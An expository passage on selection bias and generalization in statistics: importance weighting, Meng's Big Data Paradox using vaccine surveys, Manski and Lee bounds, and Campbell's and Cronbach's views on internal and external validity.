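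Continuous covariates can be worse. In Shimodaira's example the sample is more spread out than the target, so the weights have a maximum, and 100 observations are worth about 42. If the target is more spread out, the weights have no maximum. For two normal distributions with the same mean, 100 observations are worth about 83 if the sample's standard deviation is 0.8 of the target's, and about 37 if it is 0.72. Below about 0.71, the average squared weight is infinite. Corinna Cortes, Yishay Mansour and Mehryar Mohri showed in 2010 that guarantees for this kind of learning depend on the average squared weight, so weights without a maximum can still be usable if that average is finite.

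Huang and colleagues similarly derived a bound on the matching error that depends on B²/m, where B is the largest weight and m is the number of training cases. If B is 10, 10,000 cases count like 100 unweighted ones. Liu and Ziebart's *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias* (2014) also notes that reweighting has large estimation errors when the selection bias is large, and proposes a classifier designed for the worst case instead.

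A compromise is to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1, where 0 means no correction and 1 means full correction. For the women, a power of one half gives a mean of about 19.3. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) explains that the best power depends on things the researcher doesn't know, including the noise level and how wrong the model is.

Adding covariates can also increase error. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) analyses a model in which some covariates are unrelated to the outcome. Each of these that shifts by an amount τ multiplies the main term of the excess error by 1 + τ²/3. When τ is 0.5, one such covariate increases that term by 8%, and twenty multiply it by about five. This counts against Zadrozny's advice to include everything that affects selection, since a covariate that is unrelated to the outcome given the other covariates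 can be left out without causing bias.

### Neural networks that fit every training case

Shimodaira's analysis assumes a model with a limited number of parameters. Modern networks often have enough parameters to classify every training example correctly, and importance weights can then lose their effect. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks with weights that favoured one class over another by up to 256 to 1. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but for most ratios the effect later disappeared. An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not.

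A weight multiplies an example's loss. Once a neural network classifies every training example correctly, it can push all the losses towards zero together, whatever the weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explained this formally by analysing which of the many error-free solutions gradient descent tends to reach.

This resembles Shimodaira's result for a correct model, but the reason is different. A correct model gets the relation right even where the sample has few cases, whereas a network that has fitted every training case may be badly wrong there, and the weights can no longer correct it.

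Byrd and Lipton weighted classes, so their results do not directly measure how well weighting corrects covariate shift. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), found that the effect of weighting faded in the same way on the image dataset CIFAR-10, and found the same difference between L2 regularization and dropout. Its results on covariate shift were too weak to support a conclusion. Work on the early phase of training continued in 2026, judging by the title *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*.

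### How a tiny correlation ruins a huge sample

All these methods assume that the recorded covariates capture everything that links selection to the outcome. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out what happens if they fall slightly short. For any sample from a finite population, the error of the sample mean is exactly

ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation across the whole population between being in the sample and the outcome, f is the fraction of the population in the sample, and σ is the outcome's standard deviation. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it needs no assumptions. Random sampling works because it keeps ρ tiny, typically around 0.00007 for a population of 230 million.

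Meng estimated that in surveys before the 2016 US election, ρ for saying one would vote for Trump was about −0.005. Most studies would not detect a correlation that small. But the formula implies that if 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, answered a survey with that defect, the estimate would be about as accurate as one from 400 people chosen at random. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, because more data can make us more confident in a wrong estimate.

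The size of f still matters. Meng opens his paper by asking which to trust more, a 1% survey with a 60% response rate or a self-reported dataset covering 80% of the population. For the survey, f is 0.006 and the middle factor is about 12.9. For the larger dataset, the middle factor is 0.5. The survey has the smaller error only if its ρ is more than about 26 times smaller.

The 2021 vaccination campaign made it possible to check survey estimates against counts that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published from state and local offices. Bradley and colleagues did this for two very large surveys in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021). One recruited through Facebook and had about 250,000 responses a week, and the other, the Census Bureau's Household Pulse, had about 75,000. By May, the Facebook survey overestimated the share of adults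 with a first dose by 17 percentage points and Household Pulse by 14. The usual margin of error for 250,000 responses is about 0.2 points.

With roughly 255 million adults and uptake near one half, Meng's formula gives a ρ of about 0.01 for the Facebook survey and 0.005 for Household Pulse. The Facebook survey's error was about as large as the typical error of a random sample of 9 people, and Household Pulse's was about as large as that of a random sample of 13. Both estimates were already weighted, so demographic weights had not made selection ignorable.

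*Causal Modeling to Mitigate Selection Bias and Unmeasured Confounding* reports that a much smaller online survey by Axios and Ipsos, with a different design, was only 5 points too high. In India, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found average errors of 37% for a survey with a median of 25,000 respondents and 14% for one with 2,700. But smaller surveys are not reliably accurate. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with a benchmark for vaccination among people aged 18 to 59. Twenty-nine differed significantly from the benchmark, and the median error was 9.8 points.

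Researchers could measure these errors only because there was an official count of doses. The two big American surveys also asked unvaccinated people whether they were willing to get a vaccine. At the end of March 2021, the Facebook survey's state estimates of willingness were on average 8.5 percentage points lower than Household Pulse's. There was no official count of willingness to show which survey was more accurate.

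## Manski's bounds on what a selected sample can show

Heckman's correction puts the mean wage of all 1,000 women at 17.2, and reweighting puts it at 18.5. Each figure depends on an assumption that the survey can't confirm. Manski (1989), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, asked what a researcher could conclude without assuming anything about why some wages are missing. The answer is a range, which is an example of what econometricians call partial identification, where the data and assumptions limit the possible values but don't determine a single one.

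### Deriving the worst-case range

The mean for everyone is an average of two groups' means:

E[y] = E[y | S = 1] × P(S = 1) + E[y | S = 0] × P(S = 0)

Unlimited data would reveal every term except E[y | S = 0], the mean among people whose outcomes are missing. Suppose the researcher knows that every outcome lies between a floor K₀ and a ceiling K₁. The missing mean must then lie between them too, so the mean for everyone is at least

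E[y | S = 1] × P(S = 1) + K₀ × P(S = 0)

and at most the same expression with K₁ in place of K₀.

If all wage offers lie between 10 and 40, the lower end is 12 + 0.4 × 10 = 16 and the upper end is 12 + 0.4 × 40 = 28. This range holds regardless of why the 400 women are out of work. Its width is (K₁ − K₀) × P(S = 0), here 30 × 0.4 = 12, so it depends on the share of outcomes that are missing and how far they could vary, not on the sample size.

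Schooling records do not narrow the range either. It is 11.6 to 29.6 for women with little schooling and 20.4 to 26.4 for those with more, and averaging the two gives 16 to 28 again.

Wages have no obvious ceiling, so a few enormous offers could raise the mean indefinitely. Manski pointed out that a researcher can still bound the share of people above or below any given wage. If 450 of the 600 workers earn at least 15, then between 45% and 85% of all the women would earn that much if they all worked. By the same reasoning, the median for all the women must lie between the workers' 17th and 83rd percentiles.

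Manski's example was a survey of homeless people in Minneapolis, whom Irving Piliavin and Michael Sosin interviewed in December 1985 and looked for again six months later. They found 64 of the 106 men, and 21 of those 64 had a home. If none of the 42 missing men had one, 20% of all the men were housed, and if all of them did, 59% were. For women, with 14 of 31 found and 3 of those housed, the range is 10% to 65%. Manski considered both ranges informative but warned that the samples were small. The ranges overlap so much that the survey can't show whether men or women were more likely to find a home.

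### What each added assumption buys

The reservation-wage story suggests that women who take jobs have better wage offers than women who stay at home. A cautious version of this idea assumes only that non-workers' offers are no higher on average than workers'. The table shows how this assumption narrows the range.

| Assumption about non-workers' wage offers | Mean offer, all 1,000 women |
|---|---|
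| Between 10 and 40 | 16 to 28 |
| Also average no more than workers' | 16 to 20 |
| Also average no more than workers' at each level of schooling | 16 to 18.5 |
| Average the same as workers' at each level of schooling | 18.5 |

The reweighted figure of 18.5 is the top of the third range because reweighting treats the inequality as an equality. Heckman's 17.2 falls inside that range, but a researcher needs the normal curve and a value for the covariance to pick it out.

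The table illustrates what Manski, in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility, under which stronger assumptions make a researcher's conclusions less believable. This is almost a matter of logic. Anyone who believes that workers' and non-workers' offers are equal on average must also believe that non-workers' offers are no higher on average, so the weaker assumption is at least as credible as the stronger one.

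The inequality can still be false. In the earlier case where the women at home would outearn the workers, the mean was 19.7, outside the range of 16 to 18.5. If estimates of negative selection among married American women in the 1970s are correct, this assumption would have misled researchers in that period.

Manski also recommended comparing a model's estimates with the worst-case range. For women with little schooling, the version of the selection model with a long lower tail gave a mean offer of 10.1, but the worst-case range for this group starts at 11.6. That estimate would require non-workers' offers to average 7.5, below the floor of 10, so the researcher can reject that version.

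In the same sample of women, an exclusion restriction narrows the range of possible means even without the assumption that errors are normal. The worst-case range is 11.0 to 35.0 for mothers of young children and 12.2 to 24.2 for the other women. If children do not affect wage offers, both groups have the same mean, so it must lie between 12.2 and 24.2, where the ranges overlap. Heckman's estimate of 12.2 is at the bottom of this range, and only the assumption of normal errors rules out the higher values.

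Heckman and Edward Vytlacil later derived bounds from a selection model that drops normality but keeps the excluded variable. *Instrumental Variables, Selection Models, and Tight Bounds on the Average Treatment Effect* compares this model with Manski's approach and finds that the model requires stronger conditions.

Manski and John Pepper instead weakened the restriction, replacing the assumption of equal means with an inequality. They began this work in 1998 and continued it in *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables*. If employers may pay mothers less, the researcher might assume only that mothers' offers average no more than other women's. This lowers the upper end of the range for the whole group from 29.6 to 24.2 and leaves the lower end at 11.6.

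### Experiments with missing outcomes

Manski extended the approach to treatment effects in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (1990). Suppose women choose whether to take a training course, and those who take it earn 22 on average. If earnings must lie between 10 and 40, these women might have averaged anything in that range without the course, so its effect on them lies between −18 and +12. Such a range always includes zero, because the observed mean lies within the same limits as the missing one. The data alone can therefore limit the size of the effect but can't show whether it is positive or negative.

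Random assignment removes most of this uncertainty, but participants may still drop out before researchers measure the outcome. Joel Horowitz and Manski, in *Nonparametric Analysis of Randomized Experiments With Missing Covariate and Outcome Data* (2000), showed how to bound the effect without assumptions about the missing data. Suppose a trial has 200 patients in each group, and doctors follow up 180 of each. Of those, 108 treated patients (60%) and 81 controls (45%) recover.

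To find the lowest possible effect, the researcher counts every missing treated patient as ill and every missing control as recovered. The recovery rates are then 54% and 50.5%, a difference of 3.5 points. The opposite assumptions give 64% and 40.5%, a difference of 23.5 points. The treatment helped on average, whatever happened to the 40 missing patients. Horowitz and Manski call such bounds sharp, meaning they use all the information in the data.

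Researchers can also narrow the range by collecting more data. *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (2017) proposes a second, more intensive effort to reach a sample of the missing people, with worst-case bounds for those who still can't be found. Suppose the Minneapolis interviewers had searched intensively for a random 21 of the 42 missing men and found 15. The share of the men's outcomes left unaccounted for would have fallen from 40% to about 11%, and the range would have narrowed in proportion.

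### Lee's trimming of the larger group

More interviews can't reveal the wage of someone without a job. Lee (2009), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, faced this problem with the Job Corps, a US programme that gives disadvantaged people aged 16 to 24 about eight months of residential training. In the 1990s the government randomly assigned applicants to a group that could enrol or to a control group. Lee analysed 9,145 applicants with earnings and hours recorded for every week.

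Four years (208 weeks) after assignment, about 61% of the programme group had jobs, against 57% of the controls. Comparing the wages of those with jobs would therefore mix up the effect of training on pay with the effect of drawing more people into work. Horowitz and Manski's method gave a range of −0.75 to 0.80 for the effect on log wages, or from roughly halving pay to more than doubling it. The range is this wide because more than 40% of the sample had no wage, and Lee had to allow each missing wage to be anywhere from $2.46 to $15.96 an hour.

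Lee obtained a much narrower range by assuming monotonicity, which here means that the programme may have moved some people into work but moved nobody out of it. His method works as follows:

1. Out of every 1,000 people, about 610 in the programme group have jobs and about 570 would have had them anyway. So about 40 of the 610 workers, or 6.8% by Lee's more precise figures, have jobs because of the programme.
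2. The researcher can't tell which 40 they are. If they are the lowest paid, dropping the bottom 6.8% of wages leaves the people who would have worked anyway. Comparing their mean with the controls' gives the upper bound.
3. If they are the highest paid, dropping the top 6.8% gives the lower bound.

At week 208, the bounds on the log-wage effect are −0.019 and 0.093, or roughly −2% to +9%. Trimming separately within five groups, formed by predicted wage, narrows them slightly to −0.012 and 0.089. At week 90, the treatment and control groups had almost the same employment rate, so there was almost nothing to trim, and the bounds were 0.042 and 0.043. None of these bounds account for sampling error. With it included, the 95% interval was −0.004 to 0.092 at week 90 and −0.037 to 0.112 at week 208.

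Lee's main conclusion is that the programme probably raised wages as well as encouraging people to work. He estimated that the work experience participants lost during training would by itself have lowered their wages by about 5.8%, a larger fall than the week 208 interval allows. He also considered the lower bound implausible, because it requires the people whom the programme drew into work to be the best paid.

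The bounds apply only to people who would have had jobs with or without the programme. Monotonicity could also fail, for instance if counselling persuaded some participants to study instead of taking a job. If monotonicity holds and the two groups have equal employment rates, the workers in each group should have had similar characteristics before the programme. Lee checked this at week 90 and found no significant differences. This is only limited support for monotonicity, because the people the programme moved into work might have resembled those it moved out.

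### Acting on a range

Many researchers object that a range such as 16 to 28 is too wide to guide a decision. In *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, Manski acknowledged the conventional wisdom that bounds are "hard to estimate and rarely informative", but argued that it did not apply to his. The width of his bounds, as a fraction of the original range, equals the share of missing outcomes, which researchers routinely estimate anyway. He later observed that many scientists still prefer point estimates even when these have weak foundations, and argued that planning with "incredible certitude" can harm society. A planner who relies on an unsupported point estimate chooses the policy that would be best if the estimate were correct, which it may not be.

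Whether a range is too wide depends on the decision. Suppose a ministry can place the 400 non-workers in jobs at a cost of 17 an hour each, and values their work at the wages they would be offered. The worst-case range for their average offer is 10 to 40, so the scheme could gain or lose money. If the inequality holds at each level of schooling, the average is at most 16.25, so the scheme would lose money and the ministry can decide without a point estimate.

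If the cost is 15, even the narrower range doesn't settle whether to go ahead. Manski has studied minimax regret, a decision rule that selects the option whose largest possible loss, compared with the best choice in hindsight, is smallest. With offers averaging 10 to 16.25, going ahead could lose 5 an hour and holding back could forgo 1.25, so the ministry should hold back. With the worst-case range of 10 to 40, holding back could forgo 25, so it should go ahead. Assuming the inequality reverses the decision, so a planner using bounds still has to decide which assumptions to believe.

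### Bounds on an effect in another population

Recent work applies the same reasoning to trials whose results doctors or officials want to use elsewhere. Reweighting a trial to match the target population's covariates is enough only if people with the same covariates would respond alike in both places. They may not, because of unrecorded traits or differences in the treatment itself.

*Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (Asiaee, Pal and colleagues, 2026) limits the size of such differences with a single number, Λ. Among people with the same covariates and treatment, each outcome must be between 1/Λ and Λ times as common in the target as in the trial. When Λ is 1, the method gives the usual reweighted estimate. As Λ grows, the range widens towards Manski's worst case.

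To find the highest possible mean, the researcher multiplies the frequency of each outcome above a threshold by Λ and of each outcome below it by 1/Λ, choosing the threshold so that the frequencies still add up to 100%. If 60% of treated patients recover in the trial and Λ is 2, recovery in the target could be anywhere from 30% to 80%.

Asiaee and colleagues also propose reporting the smallest Λ at which the range includes zero effect. For a trial with complete follow-up and recovery rates of 60% and 45%, this is about 1.18. At that value, failures among treated patients and recoveries among controls could each be 18% more common in the target than in the trial, which would make both recovery rates about 53%. So a fairly modest shift could remove a 15-point benefit. The calculation is pessimistic if the unrecorded differences would move both groups in the same direction. In simulations, the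 intervals had the intended coverage when the true shift was within the chosen Λ.

It's hard to judge from a trial whether 1.18 is a plausible value. Asiaee, Pal and Huling (2026), in *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials*, use quantities that are easier to compare with recorded data. In their linear model, the error from an unrecorded trait is how much the trait changes the treatment effect, multiplied by the trait's average in the target minus its average in the trial. Suppose the trial of the training course had not recorded schooling. The course raises pay by 3 an hour more for women with more schooling, who make up half of the target and two thirds of the trial. The error is then 3 × (1/2 − 2/3) = −0.5, which is the gap between the trial's average effect of 3 and the true 2.5.

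A researcher can estimate how the result could change if an unrecorded trait mattered as much as a recorded covariate, such as age. The range this gives is only as credible as the belief that no unrecorded trait matters more than that covariate.

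## Campbell's priority for internal validity

Researchers who reweight a trial to match another population, or bound its effect there, assume that the trial's estimate is correct for its own participants. Donald Campbell thought researchers should establish this first. He was interested in field experiments, where people choose their own treatments, staff depart from the plan and participants drop out. He listed the ways a causal conclusion can go wrong and looked for study designs that rule them out, rather than modeling these problems with equations.

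### The definitions from 1957 to 2002

Campbell introduced the terms internal and external validity in 1957. Cook and Shadish (1994) report in *Social Experiments* that he was dissatisfied with the weak causal evidence from field studies and with laboratory findings that might not apply elsewhere. His question for internal validity was "did in fact the experimental stimulus make some significant difference in this specific instance?" and for external validity, "to what populations, settings, and variables can this effect be generalized?"

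Campbell later said he had also wanted a name for the threats to a study that randomization leaves in place, because students had picked up from R. A. Fisher's work the idea that it removes every threat. *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, a chapter of a 2002 textbook that Campbell co-wrote, points out that this account can't be quite right, because his threats to internal validity included participants dropping out, which randomization does not prevent.

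Campbell and Stanley (1963), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, kept both questions but changed "stimulus" to "treatments" and split "variables" into "treatment variables" and "measurement variables". External validity therefore explicitly covered whether another version of the treatment, or another test, would give the same result.

In 1979 Thomas Cook and Campbell divided each kind of validity in two:

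- Statistical conclusion validity: do treatment and outcome vary together?
- Internal validity: if so, is it because the treatment affects the outcome?
- Construct validity: which general terms describe the treatment and outcome that the researchers actually used?
- External validity: does the effect hold for other people, settings and times?

A Montreal hospital study from 1976 shows why construct validity matters. Nurses gave patients a short course before surgery, with a tour of the hospital and basic facts about the operation. The obvious label for this treatment, "patient education", is too broad if only the facts helped patients recover.

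Many readers wrongly thought internal validity required researchers to name the cause correctly, or to show that the result applied to a target population. In 1986 Campbell tried to prevent this misunderstanding by renaming internal validity "local molar causal validity". "Local" limited the claim to the people, place and time of the study. "Molar" meant that an experiment tests the whole treatment package, which in psychotherapy includes the therapist's manner and the diplomas on the wall as well as the technique. He also renamed external validity "proximal similarity", because he thought researchers should generalize to cases that visibly resemble the ones they studied, but neither name caught on.

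Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, kept the four types of validity but widened two of them. In 1979, construct validity had mostly concerned causes and effects, and external validity had concerned only people, settings and times. Cronbach had since argued that both kinds of generalization apply to every part of a study. The 2002 book therefore extended construct validity to the labels for people and settings, and defined external validity as concerning whether a causal relationship "holds over variation in persons, settings, treatment variables, and measurement variables". Internal validity concerns whether the treatment caused the outcome "as those variables were manipulated or measured". The book also insists that validity belongs to conclusions and not to methods, so a conclusion drawn from a randomized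 trial may have internal validity, but the trial itself doesn't.

### Threats to each kind of validity

A threat is a specific reason why a conclusion might be wrong. Campbell and Stanley listed 12, eight to internal validity and four to external validity, and later versions added more. The table gives the main ones, with examples from an imagined study of a training course that aims to raise women's pay.

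| Validity | Threat | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical conclusion | Low power | With only 20 women in the study, ordinary variation in pay hides a real gain of 1 an hour |
| | Fishing | The researcher tests 20 outcomes and reports the one that looks significant |
| | Unreliable measures | Women misremember their pay, which blurs the difference between groups |
| Internal | Unclear order of events | Employers send women on the course after promoting them |
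| | Selection | Women with more schooling are likelier to sign up |
| | History | A factory opens near the course and raises local pay |
| | Maturation | Women gain experience during the year and would have earned more anyway |
| | Regression to the mean | Women enrol after an unusually bad year, and their pay then recovers |
| | Attrition | Trained women who found no better job stop answering the survey |
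| | Testing | A skills test at the start gives women practice for the one at the end |
| | Instrumentation | The final survey counts tips as pay, and the first did not |
| Construct | Experimenter expectations | Teachers' encouragement produces the gain, and the report credits the syllabus |
| | Compensatory equalization | Staff feel sorry for the control group and coach them too |
| | Compensatory rivalry | Women in the control group work harder to prove they don't need the course |
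| | Resentful demoralization | Women in the control group feel cheated and stop looking for better jobs |
| | Treatment diffusion | Participants pass their notes to friends in the control group |
| External | Interaction with units | The course adds 4 an hour for women with more schooling and 1 for the rest |
| | Interaction with treatment variations | It works with experienced teachers, but a national scheme would have to hire beginners |
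| | Interaction with outcomes | It raises pay but not job security |
| | Interaction with settings | It works in a city with many employers and fails in a town with one |
| | Context-dependent mediation | It raises pay through a certificate that employers in another region ignore |

Random assignment deals with most threats to internal validity. It removes selection by definition, and it makes events such as a factory opening equally likely to affect both groups. It does not, however, stop people from dropping out of one group faster than the other.

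Without random assignment, researchers have to consider the threats one at a time. *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity* gives the example of WIC, an American nutrition programme for low-income mothers. Suppose a study finds that women eligible for WIC have healthier pregnancies than ineligible women. Food stamps might explain the difference. A researcher should ask whether food stamps were available to these women, whether the eligible women received them more often, and whether they would make pregnancies healthier. All three answers are probably yes, so the threat is plausible. If any answer were no, food stamps could not explain the result.

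The four construct threats that involve the control group counted as internal threats in 1979. The 2002 book moved them because they would not arise without the treatment, whereas an internal threat, such as a factory opening, could occur whether or not anyone ran a course. In one American experiment, commercial contractors taught some classes and were paid according to how much the pupils learned. The teachers in the control group could lose their jobs if the contractors did well, so they may have taught much better than usual. If so, the comparison between the groups was still fair, but it no longer compared the contractors with ordinary teaching.

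### Two threats that involve selection

Selection appears on Campbell's lists of threats to both internal and external validity. As an internal threat, it means that the groups being compared differed from the start. As an external threat, it means that people who entered the study respond to the treatment differently from people who didn't.

Suppose 300 of the 600 working women in the wage table choose to take the course, and all of them have more schooling. The course adds 4 an hour to their pay, raising their average from 23 to 27. The other 300, 200 with little schooling and 100 with more, average 17. The gap is 10, but 6 of it existed before the course.

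If the researcher instead assigns the course to the 600 workers by lottery, the gap is about 3. This is correct for these workers but higher than the 2.5 for all 1,000 women. The lottery removes the error of 6 but leaves the error of 0.5. If the course had the same effect on everyone, the error of 0.5 would disappear, but volunteers would still have earned 6 more than the others before the course.

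To remove the error of 0.5, the researcher would need to draw the participants at random from all 1,000 women, which experimenters can rarely do. In an American trial of job training for adults with intellectual disabilities, only 5% of the people invited volunteered, and the researchers screened out two thirds of those, so fewer than 2% took part. Participants with higher IQs gained more, and those with IQs below 40 gained little or nothing, so the result might not hold for the people who did not take part.

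### Why an effect must be established first

Campbell and Stanley called internal validity the "sine qua non" of experiments, the minimum without which nobody can interpret them. We can ask how far an effect extends only if there is one. Suppose the training course does not raise earnings, but the volunteers still earn 6 more than the other workers. A researcher who mistook that gap for an effect and studied where it holds would be studying where better-schooled women sign up for courses.

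More studies might not reveal the mistake. If better-schooled women volunteer in every town, ten studies in ten towns will all show a gap, and their agreement will look like strong external validity. A correct result from a narrow group doesn't mislead in this way. The effect of 3 holds for the 600 workers, and later studies can test who else it holds for.

Campbell gave priority to internal validity partly for political reasons. In *Reforms as Experiments*, Campbell (1969) urged governments to try out social programmes, learn whether they work, and then keep, imitate, modify or drop them. If a government imitates a programme because of a spurious effect, it repeats the mistake wherever it introduces the programme.

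Readers often took Campbell's claim further than he did. He and Stanley applied it only to experiments, and wrote that the ideal was a design strong in both kinds of validity, especially in research on teaching. Shadish, Cook and Campbell admit that in its weak form the claim is close to a tautology, since there is little point in running an experiment without caring whether its causal answer is right. The harder question is how to divide a limited budget, since money spent preventing dropout can't also pay for more sites. Cronbach, whose reply is the best known, thought many policymakers would accept more doubt about the cause in return for knowing how widely a finding applies.

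Protecting internal validity can also narrow the group that a study describes. Experimenters usually ask people to accept either treatment before assigning them at random, so that refusals can't differ between the groups. Cook and Shadish note that this leads people who insist on a particular treatment to leave. In 1988 Heckman and the economist Joseph Hotz questioned the value of results that apply only to people who don't mind which treatment they get, because believing in a treatment may help it work.

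Research programmes do not always establish internal validity first. The US National Institutes of Health accepts weak designs in the early phases of cancer research to avoid missing a promising drug, and prioritises external validity only in the last phase. Researchers knew that smoking was associated with lung cancer in many kinds of people and places before they knew that it caused the disease. These examples suggest that a research programme must establish internal validity before anyone acts on its findings, but need not start there.

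### Mook and Imbens on narrow results

The psychologist Douglas Mook went further in *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983), arguing that many experiments don't need external validity at all. His main example was Harry Harlow's work with infant monkeys. Harlow gave them two artificial mothers, one made of wire and one covered in cloth, and they clung to the cloth one even if only the wire one gave milk. The monkeys did not represent those in the wild, and no wild monkey has a wire mother, but Harlow was testing the theory that infants become attached to their mothers because mothers feed them. The result contradicted that theory, which predicted that the monkeys would prefer the mother with the milk.

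According to Mook, some experiments test a generalization that a theory has already made, and others show that something can happen, without any claim about how often it does. The improved theory, rather than the result itself, carries over to the outside world. He accepted that representative samples matter for predicting behaviour in a particular population, so his defence of these experiments doesn't help a ministry that wants to know how much a course would raise pay.

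In economics, the debate concerned estimates that apply only to some of the people in a study. During the Vietnam War, the US government drew birthdays by lottery to decide which men to draft, and economists used this random draw to estimate the effect of military service on earnings. Joshua Angrist found in 1990 that white veterans were earning about 15% less in the early 1980s than comparable men who had not served. This estimate, called a local average treatment effect, describes men who served only because of their lottery number. It leaves out volunteers, who would have served anyway, and men who would have avoided service whatever their number.

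Angus Deaton, Heckman and Sergio Urzúa objected that in such studies the source of random variation, rather than the economist's question, determines whose effect they estimate. Guido Imbens replied in *Better LATE Than Nothing* (2010). He agreed that economists would often prefer the average effect for everyone, but noted that the data don't identify it without further assumptions. In his view, studies with weak internal validity have little to offer policy debates, while a study with strong internal validity deserves attention even if it covers a narrow group. He suggested reporting the local estimate together with bounds like Manski's for the whole population.

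The usefulness of the local estimate depends on the policy. A government considering another draft by lottery needs to know about the earnings of men who would serve only because of their number. If it is considering higher pay to attract volunteers, the estimate describes the wrong men, even though it is internally valid.

### Replication, similarity and sampling

Campbell and Stanley did not expect any single experiment to settle how far an effect extends. They wanted researchers to repeat successful experiments at other times and under other conditions before treating the results as established. An income experiment in New Jersey, for example, guaranteed families' incomes for only three years. Its designers suspected that people would behave differently under a longer guarantee, so a later experiment in Seattle and Denver gave some families a 20-year guarantee.

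Within one study, researchers can deliberately include different kinds of people and sites. If the effect appears in all of them, it is less likely to depend on any one kind. If it doesn't, the exceptions show where the effect doesn't hold, as with a programme for drug abusers that worked in rural areas but not in cities. Over many studies, reviewers can compare results across a wider range of people, settings, treatments and outcomes than any one team could cover.

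For cases that nobody has studied, the tradition relies on similarity. If a programme to prevent smoking works in private companies, it will probably work in government offices too, because the smokers, the programme and the way of measuring smoking are much the same. But a researcher has to know which similarities matter. Cook and Shadish give the example of dolphins and sharks, which look alike but belong to different classes because of features that are less obvious. *The Generalizability of Causal Relationships* (2003) presents five principles from Cook's work that address this. Researchers should

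1. look for surface similarities between the study and the target,
2. identify differences that don't matter,
3. identify differences that do,
4. interpolate and extrapolate from the cases studied, and
5. work out why the treatment has its effect.

Random sampling would give a firmer basis for generalizing, and Shadish, Cook and Campbell strongly recommend it wherever feasible. If researchers draw participants at random and then assign treatments at random, the average effect in the sample matches the population's within sampling error. One team sampled settings this way in 1990, drawing food stamp agencies at random for an experiment on job training. Such cases are rare because sampling many sites adds to the already high cost of an experiment. The organizations that agree to random assignment may also be unusual. Researchers seldom have a list of treatments or outcomes to draw from, and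 they cannot sample historical periods at random.

Experimenters choose their cases deliberately, though Cook and Shadish concede that, in sampling theory, only random selection justifies generalizing to a whole category. Even random sampling may not be enough. Findley, Kikuta and Denly, writing about political science, argue that the way a treatment works may interact with features of the setting, and that researchers can't verify a claim about the future when they do the study.

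### No formula for a new setting

Shadish, Cook and Campbell usually count a causal relationship as general if its direction stays the same, even if its size varies. They argue that legislators often have to adopt one plan for a whole country and mainly want to avoid doing harm, and that requiring equal effects would rule out nearly every social programme. By this standard the training course generalizes, since its effects of 1 and 4 an hour are both positive. But if it costs the equivalent of 2 an hour, it is worth running only for women with more schooling, and a ministry could not tell this from the direction of the effects alone.

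A researcher using the list of threats would see that the effect might depend on schooling, but the list has no rule for turning the trial's effect of 3 into the 2.5 that holds for all 1,000 women. Reweighting by schooling would do this, and the 2002 book includes a few pages on reweighting samples, but it gives no formulas for the threats themselves. West and Thoemmes (2010), in *Campbell's and Rubin's Perspectives on Causal Inference*, explain that Campbell's general approach is to identify threats and add design features that prevent them or make them implausible, while Rubin's is to state assumptions that are mathematically sufficient to estimate the effect.

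Two researchers with the same list of threats could therefore disagree about whether the course would pay for itself in another region, and they would usually have to run another experiment there to settle it. Pearl and Bareinboim's method can sometimes derive the effect in the new region from existing data and a causal diagram instead.

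## The case for starting from the setting of use

Campbell started with a study and asked how far its result extends. Cronbach, in a 1982 book on evaluating social programmes, started from the decision someone has to make. A ministry considering the training course for a rural district wants to know what the course would do there. A trial in a city is one piece of evidence, but the ministry also needs to know about the district, for instance how its employers set pay. Writers who share Cronbach's view think the prediction depends mostly on this local knowledge.

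### Cronbach's notation for studies and decisions

Cronbach described a study by its units (the people or schools taking part), treatments, observations (the measures of outcome) and settings. Lower-case utos stands for the particular ones studied, say 600 working women, one course, one pay survey and one city. Capital UTOS stands for the categories these represent, such as urban women with jobs and short vocational courses. *UTOS, read as "star-UTOS", stands for categories that clearly differ from anything in the study, such as rural women without jobs, taught by beginners.

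Cook and Shadish explain that Cronbach used "internal validity" for the step from utos to UTOS and "external validity" for the step from UTOS to star-UTOS. Campbell's internal validity covered only the link between treatment and outcome within the study. Much of what Cronbach called internal validity was therefore external validity in Campbell's terms.

Cronbach ranked relevance above certainty about the local effect. He thought Campbell's opposite ranking reflected the conservative standards scientists apply before accepting a cause, and that people who have to choose a policy may not need those standards.

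Suppose a city trial measures the effect of the course almost exactly, but effects in two places typically differ by 2 an hour. The trial's result is then typically wrong by about 2 as a forecast for the rural district. A rough comparison within the district, typically wrong by 1, would be a better guide, although few scientists would accept it as proof that the course works. If effects typically differed by only 0.5, the city trial would be better. Whether Cronbach's ranking holds therefore depends on how much effects vary between places and how large the errors in weak local studies are.

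The statisticians Jerome Cornfield and John Tukey made a similar argument in 1956, and *External Validity and Evaluation Research* (Bernstein, Bohrnstedt and Borgatta, 1975) applied it to social programmes. Cornfield and Tukey compared inference to a bridge with an island in the middle. Statistics supports the first span, from the observations to some population, but only knowledge of the subject supports the second, from that population to the one of interest. A random sample of welfare recipients in Minneapolis–St. Paul in 1968 supports conclusions about recipients there in that year, but the welfare agency wants to know about the whole country in later years. When subject knowledge is thin, Bernstein and colleagues advise researchers to draw statistical inferences about a population closer to the one of interest, even though those inferences will be weaker.

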